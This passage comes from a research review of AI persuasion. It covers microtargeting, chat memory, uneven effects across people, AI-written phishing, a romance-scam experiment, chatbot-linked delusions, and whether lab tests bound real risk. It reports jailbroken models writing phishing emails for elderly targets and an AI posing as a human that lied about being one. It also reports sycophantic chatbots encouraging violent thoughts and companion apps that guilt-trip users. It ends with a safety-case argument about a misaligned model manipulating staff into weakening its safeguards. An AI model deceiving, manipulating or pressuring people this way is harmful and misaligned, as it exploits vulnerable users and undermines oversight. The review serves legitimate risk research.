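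Telling people about the tailoring didn't clearly weaken its effect. In one of the iPhone experiments, some participants learned that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities, and the effect of matching ads to personality did not change significantly. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports a similar result for pop-up warnings shown with real political ads from Facebook.

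### Political messages based on demographics

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used a more demanding comparison. Its 8,587 American participants first gave ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. Most then read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had written to persuade them on one of four issues. Some messages drew on one to nine of the reader's attributes, some drew on false ones, and some were meant to persuade anyone. A control group read no message. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

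| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **6.2** | **4.8** | **3.1** |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Messages based on nine attributes were not clearly more persuasive than those based on one. If the researchers had left out the generic message, the NATO result would have looked like a success for microtargeting, because messages tailored to the right attributes had an effect of 5.6 points, compared with 1.0 for those tailored to the wrong ones.

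Personal information made GPT-4 less persuasive, which is odd because it could still have given everyone its best general argument. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. The instructions also told GPT-4 to choose arguments that suited the reader's attributes, which could have steered it away from stronger ones.

Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages and that simple demographics gave it too little to work with. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first point. Readers of tailored messages were only about four percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would best persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. On the second point, they answer that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political views,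 and that campaigns have this information about voters but seldom have personality scores. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about what a campaign could have done with a voter database and GPT-4, but weaker evidence about an AI that knows someone well.

Other experiments also found little or inconsistent benefit from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), most AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and microtargeted messages did not clearly outperform a single generic one. In the two studies of donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second, and appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worst in both. A campaign that guesses people's characteristics from limited data therefore risks doing worse with tailored messages than it would with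 generic ones.

### When the AI can reply

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a larger benefit in live debates. They had 900 people in the US debate either GPT-4 or another participant, arguing an assigned side of a proposition such as compulsory school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured on a five-point scale whether people had moved towards their opponent's side. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information.

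| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure combines GPT-4's advantage over a human with the advantage of having the information. Dividing the odds for the two versions of GPT-4 (1.812 by 1.219) gives an increase in the odds of about 49% from personalisation alone. This difference barely reached statistical significance (P = 0.04), so its true size is very uncertain. On topics where people tended to have strong opinions, even the comparison with human opponents was inconclusive.

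In their 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation much more precisely and tried three methods. They gave some models the person's opening rating and a written explanation of it. They trained others on conversations that included this information and nine further details, such as age, ideology and trust in AI. They also gave the same data to their reward model.

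Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 0–100 scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No personalisation method added more than one point in any of the experiments. A lack of personal data can't fully explain the small gain, because the models had people's own reasons for their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as evidence that people differ only a little in which political messages persuade them.

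Another explanation is that the models without personal information soon picked some up during the conversation, which typically lasted seven turns. Someone who writes that she can't afford her rent, for example, has told the AI more about how to argue with her on housing than her age or party would. Because models in both groups could adapt to what people said, the experiment measured only the added benefit of knowing about a person in advance.

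This might also explain why information given in advance seemed to help more in the debates. Participants argued a side they had been given, so their messages may have revealed little about their own views. GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so its choice of argument mattered. A model that makes many claims is likely to include one that suits the listener, even without information about them. Nobody has tested these explanations directly, and the larger effect in the debates could also be partly due to chance.

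The effect of tailoring probably also depends on the subject. One person can have good reason to visit Rome for its nightlife and another for its museums, but the best argument for sanctions on China may be much the same for everyone.

### Chat history and memory

Chatbots now often keep notes on past conversations, and these notes can contain far more about a person than a demographic survey. The secret experiment on Reddit used people's earlier posts, but its released data can't show whether this made its messages more persuasive.

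*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory by having 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group's AI received summaries of each participant's earlier conversations. Another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life events and habits. The control group's AI started afresh each day.

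People in both personalised groups noticed that the AI knew more about them. But they felt no closer to it than the control group did, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it in a final test. The memory group accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

After the first conversation, both personalised groups said they were less willing to follow the AI's advice than the control group, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI seems to know them too soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the memory group's AI had no earlier conversations to draw on that day and had only been instructed to personalise its replies. Those instructions may have made its advice less appealing. Over the five days, the gap between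 the questionnaire-profile group and the control group mostly closed.

Memory may have a more important effect on what people reveal. The number of personal details in people's messages rose over the five days in every group, but faster in the memory group. This result was also exploratory. If it holds up, an AI with memory would gradually collect better material for persuasion, even if memory did not make it more persuasive at first.

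The AI in this study was giving advice, not arguing for a position. Nobody appears to have tested an AI that uses months of someone's private conversations to change that person's mind. Those conversations could include the person's fears, whom they trust, and which arguments have persuaded them before. None of the political experiments gave a model comparable information, so their small effects don't show that it would help little.

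Months of conversation give an AI information about a person, but they also change how the person sees the AI, and a test would have to separate these two effects. Researchers could ask long-term chatbot users for permission to use their chat histories, then randomly assign each user to be persuaded by either their usual assistant or an unfamiliar one, with or without access to the history. If only the history mattered, a stranger who obtained someone's chat logs could be as persuasive as the assistant. If familiarity mattered more, the greater risk would come from whoever controls the assistant.

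## Can a small average effect hide strong influence over particular people?

Most persuasion studies report an average effect, which doesn't show how the change is divided among participants. Suppose 1,000 people rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot, and their average rating rises by 2 points. Every person's rating could have risen by 2 points, or 50 people's ratings could have risen by 40 points while the other 950 stayed the same.

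| What happens to the 1,000 people | Total change in points | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| All of them move up by 2 | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 2 |
| 20 move from 0 to 100 and 980 don't move | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 2 |
| 600 move up by 10 and 400 move down by 10 | 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000 | 2 |

If everyone moves by 2 points, nobody's opinion changes much, and only people who started just below the midpoint change sides. If 20 people move by 100 points, the chatbot has turned 20 firm opponents into firm supporters. Only the second pattern would help a fraudster or someone trying to turn an official.

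### Why a trial can't measure the effect on one person

Researchers can't directly measure how far a conversation moved one person, because they can't observe both the rating she gave afterwards and the rating she would have given at that moment without the conversation. Random assignment solves this problem for groups, because two large groups chosen by chance should give about the same average rating if nobody tries to persuade them. Comparing the groups lets researchers estimate the conversation's average effect, but not its effect on each participant.

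The change in a person's rating is not a reliable measure of how much the arguments influenced them. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 may have found the arguments convincing, or may have misread the question the first time.

Researchers can still learn something about how effects vary by comparing the average effect in different subgroups, such as older and younger people, if they define the subgroups by facts recorded before the conversation. But each result is an average, and researchers can find susceptible people this way only if they measured whatever makes those people susceptible. Comparing many subgroups also produces some differences by chance.

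The spread of the ratings can also show that a conversation affected people differently. If it moved everyone by the same amount, the treated group's ratings would be higher than the control group's but no more spread out, so a wider spread means that the effect varied. An equal spread doesn't prove that the effect was the same for everyone, because the conversation might have moved some people towards the extremes and others towards the middle.

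Repeated measurement helps separate real changes from random ones. If someone's rating has stayed between 38 and 42 on five occasions, a jump to 80 after a conversation probably isn't random. Medical researchers sometimes switch a treatment on and off several times in the same patient, but that works badly for persuasion because people can't forget an argument at will. Researchers can instead try to persuade the same person on several subjects and see whether some people change their views every time. The 2026 contests between AI and human experts suited this approach because participants could return for sessions on different policies.

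### How large a study would have to be

Suppose a conversation moves 1% of people by 50 points and has no effect on anyone else. The average rises by only 0.5 points. If the changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the number of participants needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 14,000

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

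With 1,000 people per group, a study could reliably detect only an average change of at least about 1.9 points. Even if the susceptible 1% moved from 0 to 100, the average would rise by 1 point, and the study would probably miss it. Kalla's eight-week experiment probably had groups of roughly this size. Its tiny average effect is good evidence about users on average, but it doesn't rule out a strong effect on a few of them.

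A study with 14,000 people per group would probably detect the half-point average effect, but the average alone would not show whether a few people had moved a lot or every participant had moved by half a point.

Counting large changes works better. If ordinary fluctuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about 0.4% of the control group will move up by at least 40 points by chance. About 1.1% of the treated group will move up that much. A study needs only about 2,100 people per group to detect that difference reliably, if the researchers choose the 40-point threshold in advance. They would expect about 8 large changes in the control group and 24 in the treated group, so the conversation would account for about 16 of the 24, though they couldn't tell which 16. Real studies would probably need more people, because careless answers produce more large jumps than a bell curve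 predicts.

### How much people differed in the experiments

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how unevenly AI persuades people. In the first experiment, promoting a conspiracy theory and arguing against one had similar average effects, but changes of at least 40 points were more than twice as common when the AI argued against the theory (16% of people, compared with 7%).

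One participant began 49% sure of the theory about chemicals from aircraft and was 99% sure after GPT-4o promoted it with invented evidence. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered this to 10%. Both changes happened within a single session, so a large change on a rating scale can evidently be easy to reverse.

The experiments had no control group that talked about something else, because earlier studies had found almost no average change in such groups. That is a good reason to trust the average effects but a weaker reason to trust the counts of large changes. Ratings in a control group could rise sharply for some people and fall sharply for others without changing the average, so chance may account for some of the 16% and the 7%.

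Costello and colleagues also pooled all four experiments and used a machine-learning method to find which characteristics predicted larger changes. They measured the gap between belief after the AI promoted a theory and belief after it argued against one. The estimated gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Age, race and political identity did not reliably predict susceptibility.

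A twofold difference between quarters is substantial, but each quarter's figure is an average over about 1,000 people. If 1% of all participants were extraordinarily susceptible and all of them fell into the most movable quarter, they would make up only 4% of it.

In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI's lead over human persuaders in 49 subgroups. Where the lead was statistically significant, it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. It was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for those who knew more). It was also larger among people who started out less favourable to the policy, partly because they had more room to move. These figures measure AI's advantage over human persuaders, not how far it moved each subgroup. There was no sign of an enormous lead in any subgroup, but none of the subgroups consisted of people chosen for their vulnerability.

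AI converted 48% of its opponents in the contests, but this rate is a poor measure of how strongly it influenced anyone. Its average effect of about 13 points was enough to move many mild opponents across the midpoint, and some would have crossed it after a neutral chat, because ratings fluctuate.

### When one person is enough

In an election with a million voters, completely changing one person's mind almost never affects the result. But if one official can approve a contract alone, or one executive can release company funds, a persuader may only need to change that person's mind. The average effect on the public is then a poor guide to the risk. It is also a poor guide to the risk for a lonely user, who can be harmed no matter how many other users are fine.

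A persuader who needs only one success can also try several people. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of getting any one employee to reveal a password, and it approaches 20 employees who decide independently. The chance that at least one reveals it is 64%. A developer who saw only the 95% failure rate might underestimate this risk.

### Who clicks on an AI's email

Experiments with phishing emails avoid part of the averaging problem. These emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information, and spear-phishing emails are tailored to the recipient. Nobody can click a link they haven't received, so the click rate is the share of recipients the email worked on.

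*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a test on 101 participants. An AI system looked up public information about each target and wrote an email. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% in the control group. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had only about 25 people, so the AI could have been considerably better or worse than the experts. The gap between the tailored and control emails is too large to be due to chance.

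In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) used prompts that got around AI models' safeguards to produce phishing emails. They sent 268 emails to 108 older volunteers in California, because fraudsters often target older people. One email offered free coffee at a charity event. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank stopped it.

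The experiment included no emails written by people, so it can't show that AI made the volunteers more likely to click. Clicking also doesn't mean that a person would have lost money. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated how suspicious emails looked. Compared with harmless emails, they rated real phishing emails as clearly more suspicious and AI-written spear-phishing emails as slightly less suspicious. This shows that people can no longer rely on clumsy writing as a warning sign, though the ratings don't measure how many people would have clicked.

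### A week with a false friend

Romance-baiting scams take much longer, because the scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages before persuading the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims of these scams and 145 people who had worked in them, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, and a few senior specialists then took the money.

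The interviews show why an average effect is a bad guide to fraud. Early on, scammers look for people who have money and seem lonely, responsive and unsceptical, and they drop the rest rather than spend weeks on them. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 are highly susceptible, and one round of filtering keeps all 10 but drops nine-tenths of the others. The susceptible share rises from 1% to about 9%, and a second such round would raise it to about half. The scammer can then do well with messages that would fail on almost everyone in a random sample.

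The researchers also ran an experiment on the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The AI made small typing mistakes, waited before replying and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both partners followed plans based on real scammers' methods but kept the relationship platonic.

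On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partner with 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. One volunteer briefly suspected it was an AI and asked, but believed its claim that it was typing between work projects.

The study is unusual because it combines a long relationship with a real request, but it is weak evidence that AI is better than people at getting others to comply. On those counts, the difference in app installations would be statistically significant only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's. The apps also differed, as the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced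 scammers. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end.

Installing a harmless app is also much easier than handing over savings. The people Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that scam operations leave the final request for money to their most skilled workers. All 34 interviewees asked about AI since mid-2024 had used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None reported an operation that AI ran from start to finish, and some said trafficked workers were still cheaper. There is stronger evidence that AI can do much of the work of building trust than that it can complete the fraud.

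### Harm that nobody intended

A scammer chooses a victim and a goal. Most reports of psychological harm from chatbots instead describe a person who develops delusional beliefs over weeks or months of conversation, without anyone having set out to create them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, such as flattery or excessive agreement, and about a fifth misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

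Many participants in this case series came from a support group for people with such experiences, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common these spirals are. It also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and chatbots may have flattered those users just as much.

Psychiatric records cover more people but give less detail. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 Danish patients' records that found cases where chatbot use appeared to have worsened delusions and possibly mania, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Futurism reports that 181 notes mentioned chatbots, and Moore and colleagues report that 38 patients had signs of possible harm. That is 0.07% of the patients, but it isn't a rate of harm, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot and staff would have recorded chatbot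 use only if it came up.

Case reports show how hard it is to tell whether a chatbot caused a person's delusions. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who came to spend most evenings alone with an AI. He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages, so his illness may have driven his chatbot use as well as being driven by it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot's support for a patient's delusions as one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

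*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how rare such conversations are. It used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At a rate of one in 1,000, a trial in which 1,000 people each had one ordinary conversation would include about one severe case on average. A service with a million conversations a day would have up to 1,000 a day.

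These figures mostly describe potential harm, because a chat log seldom shows what the user did next. But some users did act on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others sent personal messages it had written for them and regretted it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that relies on user ratings to find harmful conversations would therefore miss many of them.

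Chatbots that agree with users' own ideas can be dangerous to some people, but that doesn't show that an attacker could lead the same people to a belief the attacker chose. In many of the delusional spirals, the chatbot strengthened ideas the user was already developing. An attacker would have to change the direction of someone's thinking, which may be much harder.

Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, fall between deliberate influence and accidental harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six of these apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. The manipulation was meant to increase use of the app, not to change beliefs, and it kept people engaged for longer. The same article cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming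 than an AI companion, so strong attachment is not the usual result.

### What longer trials add

Randomised trials can separate the effects of a chatbot from the problems people bring to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some people got a warm AI that sought a relationship and others got a cool, formal one.

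People who talked to the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 0–100 scale. This distress grew over the month, even as people found the warm AI less engaging. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Because people were randomly assigned to versions, the AI's warmth probably caused the extra attachment. But 6 points is again an average, and the study measured attachment, not whether the AI could use that attachment to change someone's mind.

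Weekly measurements let researchers follow individuals as well as groups. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for this approach because a minority of users seem to drift into delusion or crisis over days or weeks, with no single turning point. A study that measures people only at the start and the end could miss someone who got much worse in the second week and dropped out in the third.

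Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so those who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

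Participants used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. The young man who spent most of his evenings with an AI would have been far outside that range. The trial gives evidence about light use, but extending its trend to several hours a day would be a guess.

### The people who rarely take part

The people whose susceptibility matters most are the least likely to be in these studies. Online panels don't pay enough to attract many senior officials or executives. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, note that the in-demand experts who are most important to study are the hardest and most expensive to recruit.

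Results from ordinary participants could overstate or understate AI's influence on such people. An expert on the subject may be harder to persuade, as the AI's smaller lead among better-informed participants suggests. But she may also depend on an AI's summary of material she has no time to read, whereas a survey participant has little at stake and no working relationship with the AI.

Vulnerable people are missing for a different reason, which is that an ethical study of deception should screen them out. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress before their romance-scam experiment, which removed some of the people a scammer would most want to find. Linch notes that ethical limits also restrain the AI. The most susceptible people are therefore unlikely to encounter the most manipulative AI in a study, though a criminal could use such an AI on them.

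*DelusionEval* (2026) points out that existing collections of general chatbot conversations don't capture how vulnerable people use chatbots over long periods. Researchers can reach some of these people through organisations they already belong to, as Heiding and Lermen did with a seniors' community and a computer club. But an older person who goes to a computer club may be more alert to fraud than one who is isolated at home.

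## Can a laboratory result show that a model is or is not dangerous?

A high score on a persuasion test is evidence of danger only if someone could recreate the test's favourable conditions outside the laboratory. For a low score to be evidence of safety, the test must have been at least as easy as the real task, and the model must have performed as well as it could. If a developer makes the test easier, for example by giving the model an attentive and trusting listener, a low score becomes stronger evidence of safety, but a high score becomes weaker evidence of danger.

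A hypothetical example shows how much each result should change a developer's estimate of the danger. Suppose 10% of new models could help someone swing a national election, and 95% of those score high on a laboratory persuasion test. Of the models that couldn't, 80% also score high, because they argue well but don't help anyone reach voters. A high score raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only about 12%, while a low score reduces it to about 3%. But if half of all models refuse to do the test, whatever their ability, and the developer counts a refusal as a low score, a low score reduces the probability only to about 9%.

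Refusals affect real tests. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to promote conspiracy theories for Costello and colleagues. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, by Costello, Looi and colleagues, reports that people may be able to bypass the safeguards that make models refuse. A refusal is useful evidence about a safeguard, but it doesn't support an argument that the model is incapable of harmful persuasion.

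### What makes a test too easy or too hard

The table lists the main differences between a typical test and the real world. A difference inflates the result if it makes the model look more influential than it would be there, and deflates it if it makes the model look less influential.

| Difference | In a typical test | Outside | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Researchers pay people to stay | Most people never reply, though staff have to read an AI's work | Inflates it for mass persuasion, much less for staff |
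| Opinions | Policies that few people feel strongly about | Party loyalties and long-held beliefs | Inflates |
| Stakes | A rating, a signature or a few pence | A vote, savings or a job | Inflates |
| Trust | Little reason to suspect the chatbot | People may know who is behind it | Inflates |
| Opposition | Nobody argues back for the other side | Rivals, friends and colleagues do | Inflates |
| Timing | Researchers measure within minutes | The decision may come months later | Inflates, except for acts that people can't undo |
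| Length of contact | One conversation | Weeks or years | Deflates |
| Honesty | Ethical rules limit lying | A criminal can lie about anything | Deflates, mainly when the conclusion is false |
| Relationship | The persuader is a stranger | The persuader may be a familiar assistant or false friend | Deflates |
| Tools | Text only | Web searches, fake documents and many accounts | Deflates |
| Elicitation | Often one prompt, with safeguards on | Special training and many attempts | Deflates |
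| Age of model | Often months old at publication | The newest available | Deflates |

Some of these biases are much larger than others, so they don't cancel out. In the expert contests, Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed an engagement check, then lost 5% or fewer before the final rating. In texting campaigns, at least 98% of recipients never have a long exchange, according to Vector Political's figures. No other difference in the table has a measured effect that large.

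The choice of topics also affects the result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr wanted to see whether disclosure reduces persuasion where persuasion occurs, so they picked 60 policies on which AI had already moved people relatively far. Their 12.6-point shift is therefore not an estimate for political questions in general, and a developer that used it to describe its model's overall influence would overstate that influence. Tadepalli suspects that volunteers also inflate the results of such studies, because they may not hold their beliefs very strongly.

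Trust in the chatbot may also depend on what people believe they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with people about topics such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change it.

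If this result holds more widely, tests in which people know they are talking to a chatbot overstate what the same model could achieve while posing as a person. But the result may not hold for beliefs people care about. In the earlier study of conspiracy theories, those who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by about as much as everyone else. People may defend a favourite conspiracy theory against anyone, while few will strongly defend evening exercise.

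Researchers know less about how much the differences that make laboratory tests understate a model's influence matter. A ban on lying probably makes a model only slightly less persuasive about ordinary policy. The ban matters more when the conclusion is false, as with most conspiracy theories, and the test would then miss most of what a liar could do with the same model.

A single-session test also doesn't measure how any trust the model gains might affect later conversations. Costello and colleagues found that people rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it had promoted a conspiracy theory than when it had argued against one. They also came away with more trust in AI. If that trust lasted, a second attempt to mislead them would start with more trust than the first.

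Weak elicitation can have a large effect. Linch points out that GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's argument-rating task, but about the 98th when the Zurich team secretly posted the model's replies on the same forum. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because different people judged the replies and the Zurich accounts could lie. But Linch considers the unethical experiment more realistic because a real manipulator could lie too.

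The UK AI Security Institute stresses that training and prompting strongly affect how persuasive a model is. A developer that tests only its released model with a single prompt may therefore miss much of what a determined user could get out of it. The expert contests had this limitation, since the AI used one strategy for political opinions and had no special training in persuasion.

Newer models may be more persuasive, but there is no clear sign of a sudden jump. The latest models in the contests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points along with the others. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 produced the 12.6-point shift that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured. The comparison is rough because their experiment used different topics and had no group that chatted about something neutral.

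### Bounds on mass persuasion

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part of influencing people. Getting their attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is even harder. Simon expects these bottlenecks to limit AI for the foreseeable future, and they limit good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a health service that wants a chatbot to persuade people to quit smoking first has to get smokers to use it.

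The field evidence mostly supports this view, including the eight-week experiment by Kalla and the low response to campaigns' AI texts. However, attention is scarcer for a campaign, which has to buy it or ask for it, than for a company with a popular chatbot, which already has it. Simon also defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. This definition leaves out deception, so reassurance about persuasion doesn't necessarily extend to fraud.

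Hackenburg and colleagues put more weight on what happens once people engage with an AI. They argue that text conversation is already an important political medium. Campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and those in India and Brazil use WhatsApp heavily. For people who have a long exchange with a campaign's chatbot, a laboratory result is a reasonable first estimate of its effect. The researchers also accept that it is hard to get unpaid people to talk for 14 minutes, and that identity checks on platforms may keep AI persuaders away from their targets. Their argument is compatible with Simon's, which is mainly about how many people an AI can reach.

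Hackenburg and colleagues add that the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion replaces. An AI adds its full effect of 13 points if the voter would otherwise have heard from nobody, but if it replaces a professional canvasser, it adds only its lead over the canvasser, about 6 points. Laboratory studies can measure both numbers but can't show which one applies.

If a campaign's model and prompts are no better than those in a well-run test, the effect measured in the test is a practical upper bound on the average shift in a population's views after one round of contact. This is because people who ignore a message hardly change their views, and those who answer are seldom more attentive than paid participants. The test result is not a lower bound, because a campaign that reaches nobody has no effect. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound for years of daily use, because nobody knows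 whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up.

A low score is somewhat reassuring if the developer tried hard to get a high one. A model that hardly persuades attentive people in a conversation is unlikely to persuade an electorate with a text message. Frontier models don't get low scores, so their developers have to consider who could use the models and whom those users could reach.

### One chosen person

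An opinion score from a laboratory test is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well a fraudster could persuade a victim, or a model could persuade an engineer to approve its work. The score could be too low because the persuader may have weeks, false documents and a friendly relationship with the target. It could be too high because the target may be suspicious, have a lot to lose, and ask a colleague before acting. The largest known source of inflation in these scores is that people give messages less attention outside the laboratory, but that may not apply if reading the AI's messages is part of the target's job.

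Tests of real actions are more informative, especially when the model succeeds. The romance-scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues showed that an AI can get some trusting people to install a harmless app. A failure would have shown less, because another approach might have worked on the same people.

Linch estimates that current AI falls between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, using a broad definition that includes attracting attention, building relationships, deceiving people and even inventing ideologies. The expert contests tested only a small part of this. Under Linch's definition, it makes sense to count the lack of visible effects in the world as evidence against AI's persuasive ability, because attracting attention is one of the skills included.

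The estimate is less useful for judging a particular risk. An AI could be poor at attracting a crowd but excellent at arguing with one person in writing, which is the skill that matters if that person is checking its work. The lack of visible effects may also mean that few people have tried to use AI this way, or that successful attempts stay hidden. And much of the work in a fraud, such as building trust, doesn't require professional skill, so an AI with ordinary social skills could do it in thousands of conversations at once.

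In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, which is easiest when it's true. A very capable AI could be far better than people at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is persuading. Binder treats this kind of honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive such an AI could be, since any ability to manipulate people would add to it.

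Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post had little formal power. Senators got their committee places largely by seniority, and many had places they didn't especially want. Johnson looked across all 203 places for trades that would leave senators better off, and he gained influence because they were grateful to him for arranging them. He did the same with votes, campaign money and local projects. Many senators took the deals even though they disliked and distrusted him.

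An AI could look for such trades among far more people, and each success would give it more information and more people willing to deal with it. Honest persuasion could then become dangerous. Everyone might prefer that the AI not grow so powerful, but a person who refuses a good deal gives up its benefits and barely slows the AI down. Binder thinks competing AIs might limit this by offering better terms, or people might use their own AIs to check the offers. But a small advantage could grow until one AI dominated.

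This lower bound is an argument about very capable future systems, and no experiment has measured it. It holds only if there are many good deals that people have missed, the AI can learn what people want, and people trust it to deliver. Johnson also had an official position and years to use it. Still, Binder identifies something that existing tests leave out. In almost all of them the model can offer only words, so a model could fail every test of manipulation and still gain influence by being useful.

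### A sample inability argument

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, describe how a developer could argue that a model cannot manipulate the developer's staff. A direct argument relies on the model failing realistic tests with human participants. Their example threshold is 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task.

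That standard requires a very large study. To reach 99% confidence, the developer needs about 4,600 independent attempts at each task if the model never succeeds, and about 6,600 if it succeeds once. A study of 22 people, the size of the romance-scam experiment, could rule out only success rates above about 19%, even if every participant refused.

The argument below follows their approach. Its conclusion is that the model can't persuade an employee to weaken the safeguards around it.

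| Premise | Does current evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer has identified every way the model might try. | Partly. Dassanayake and colleagues cover bribery, blackmail, argument and deception, but no list is certain to be complete. |
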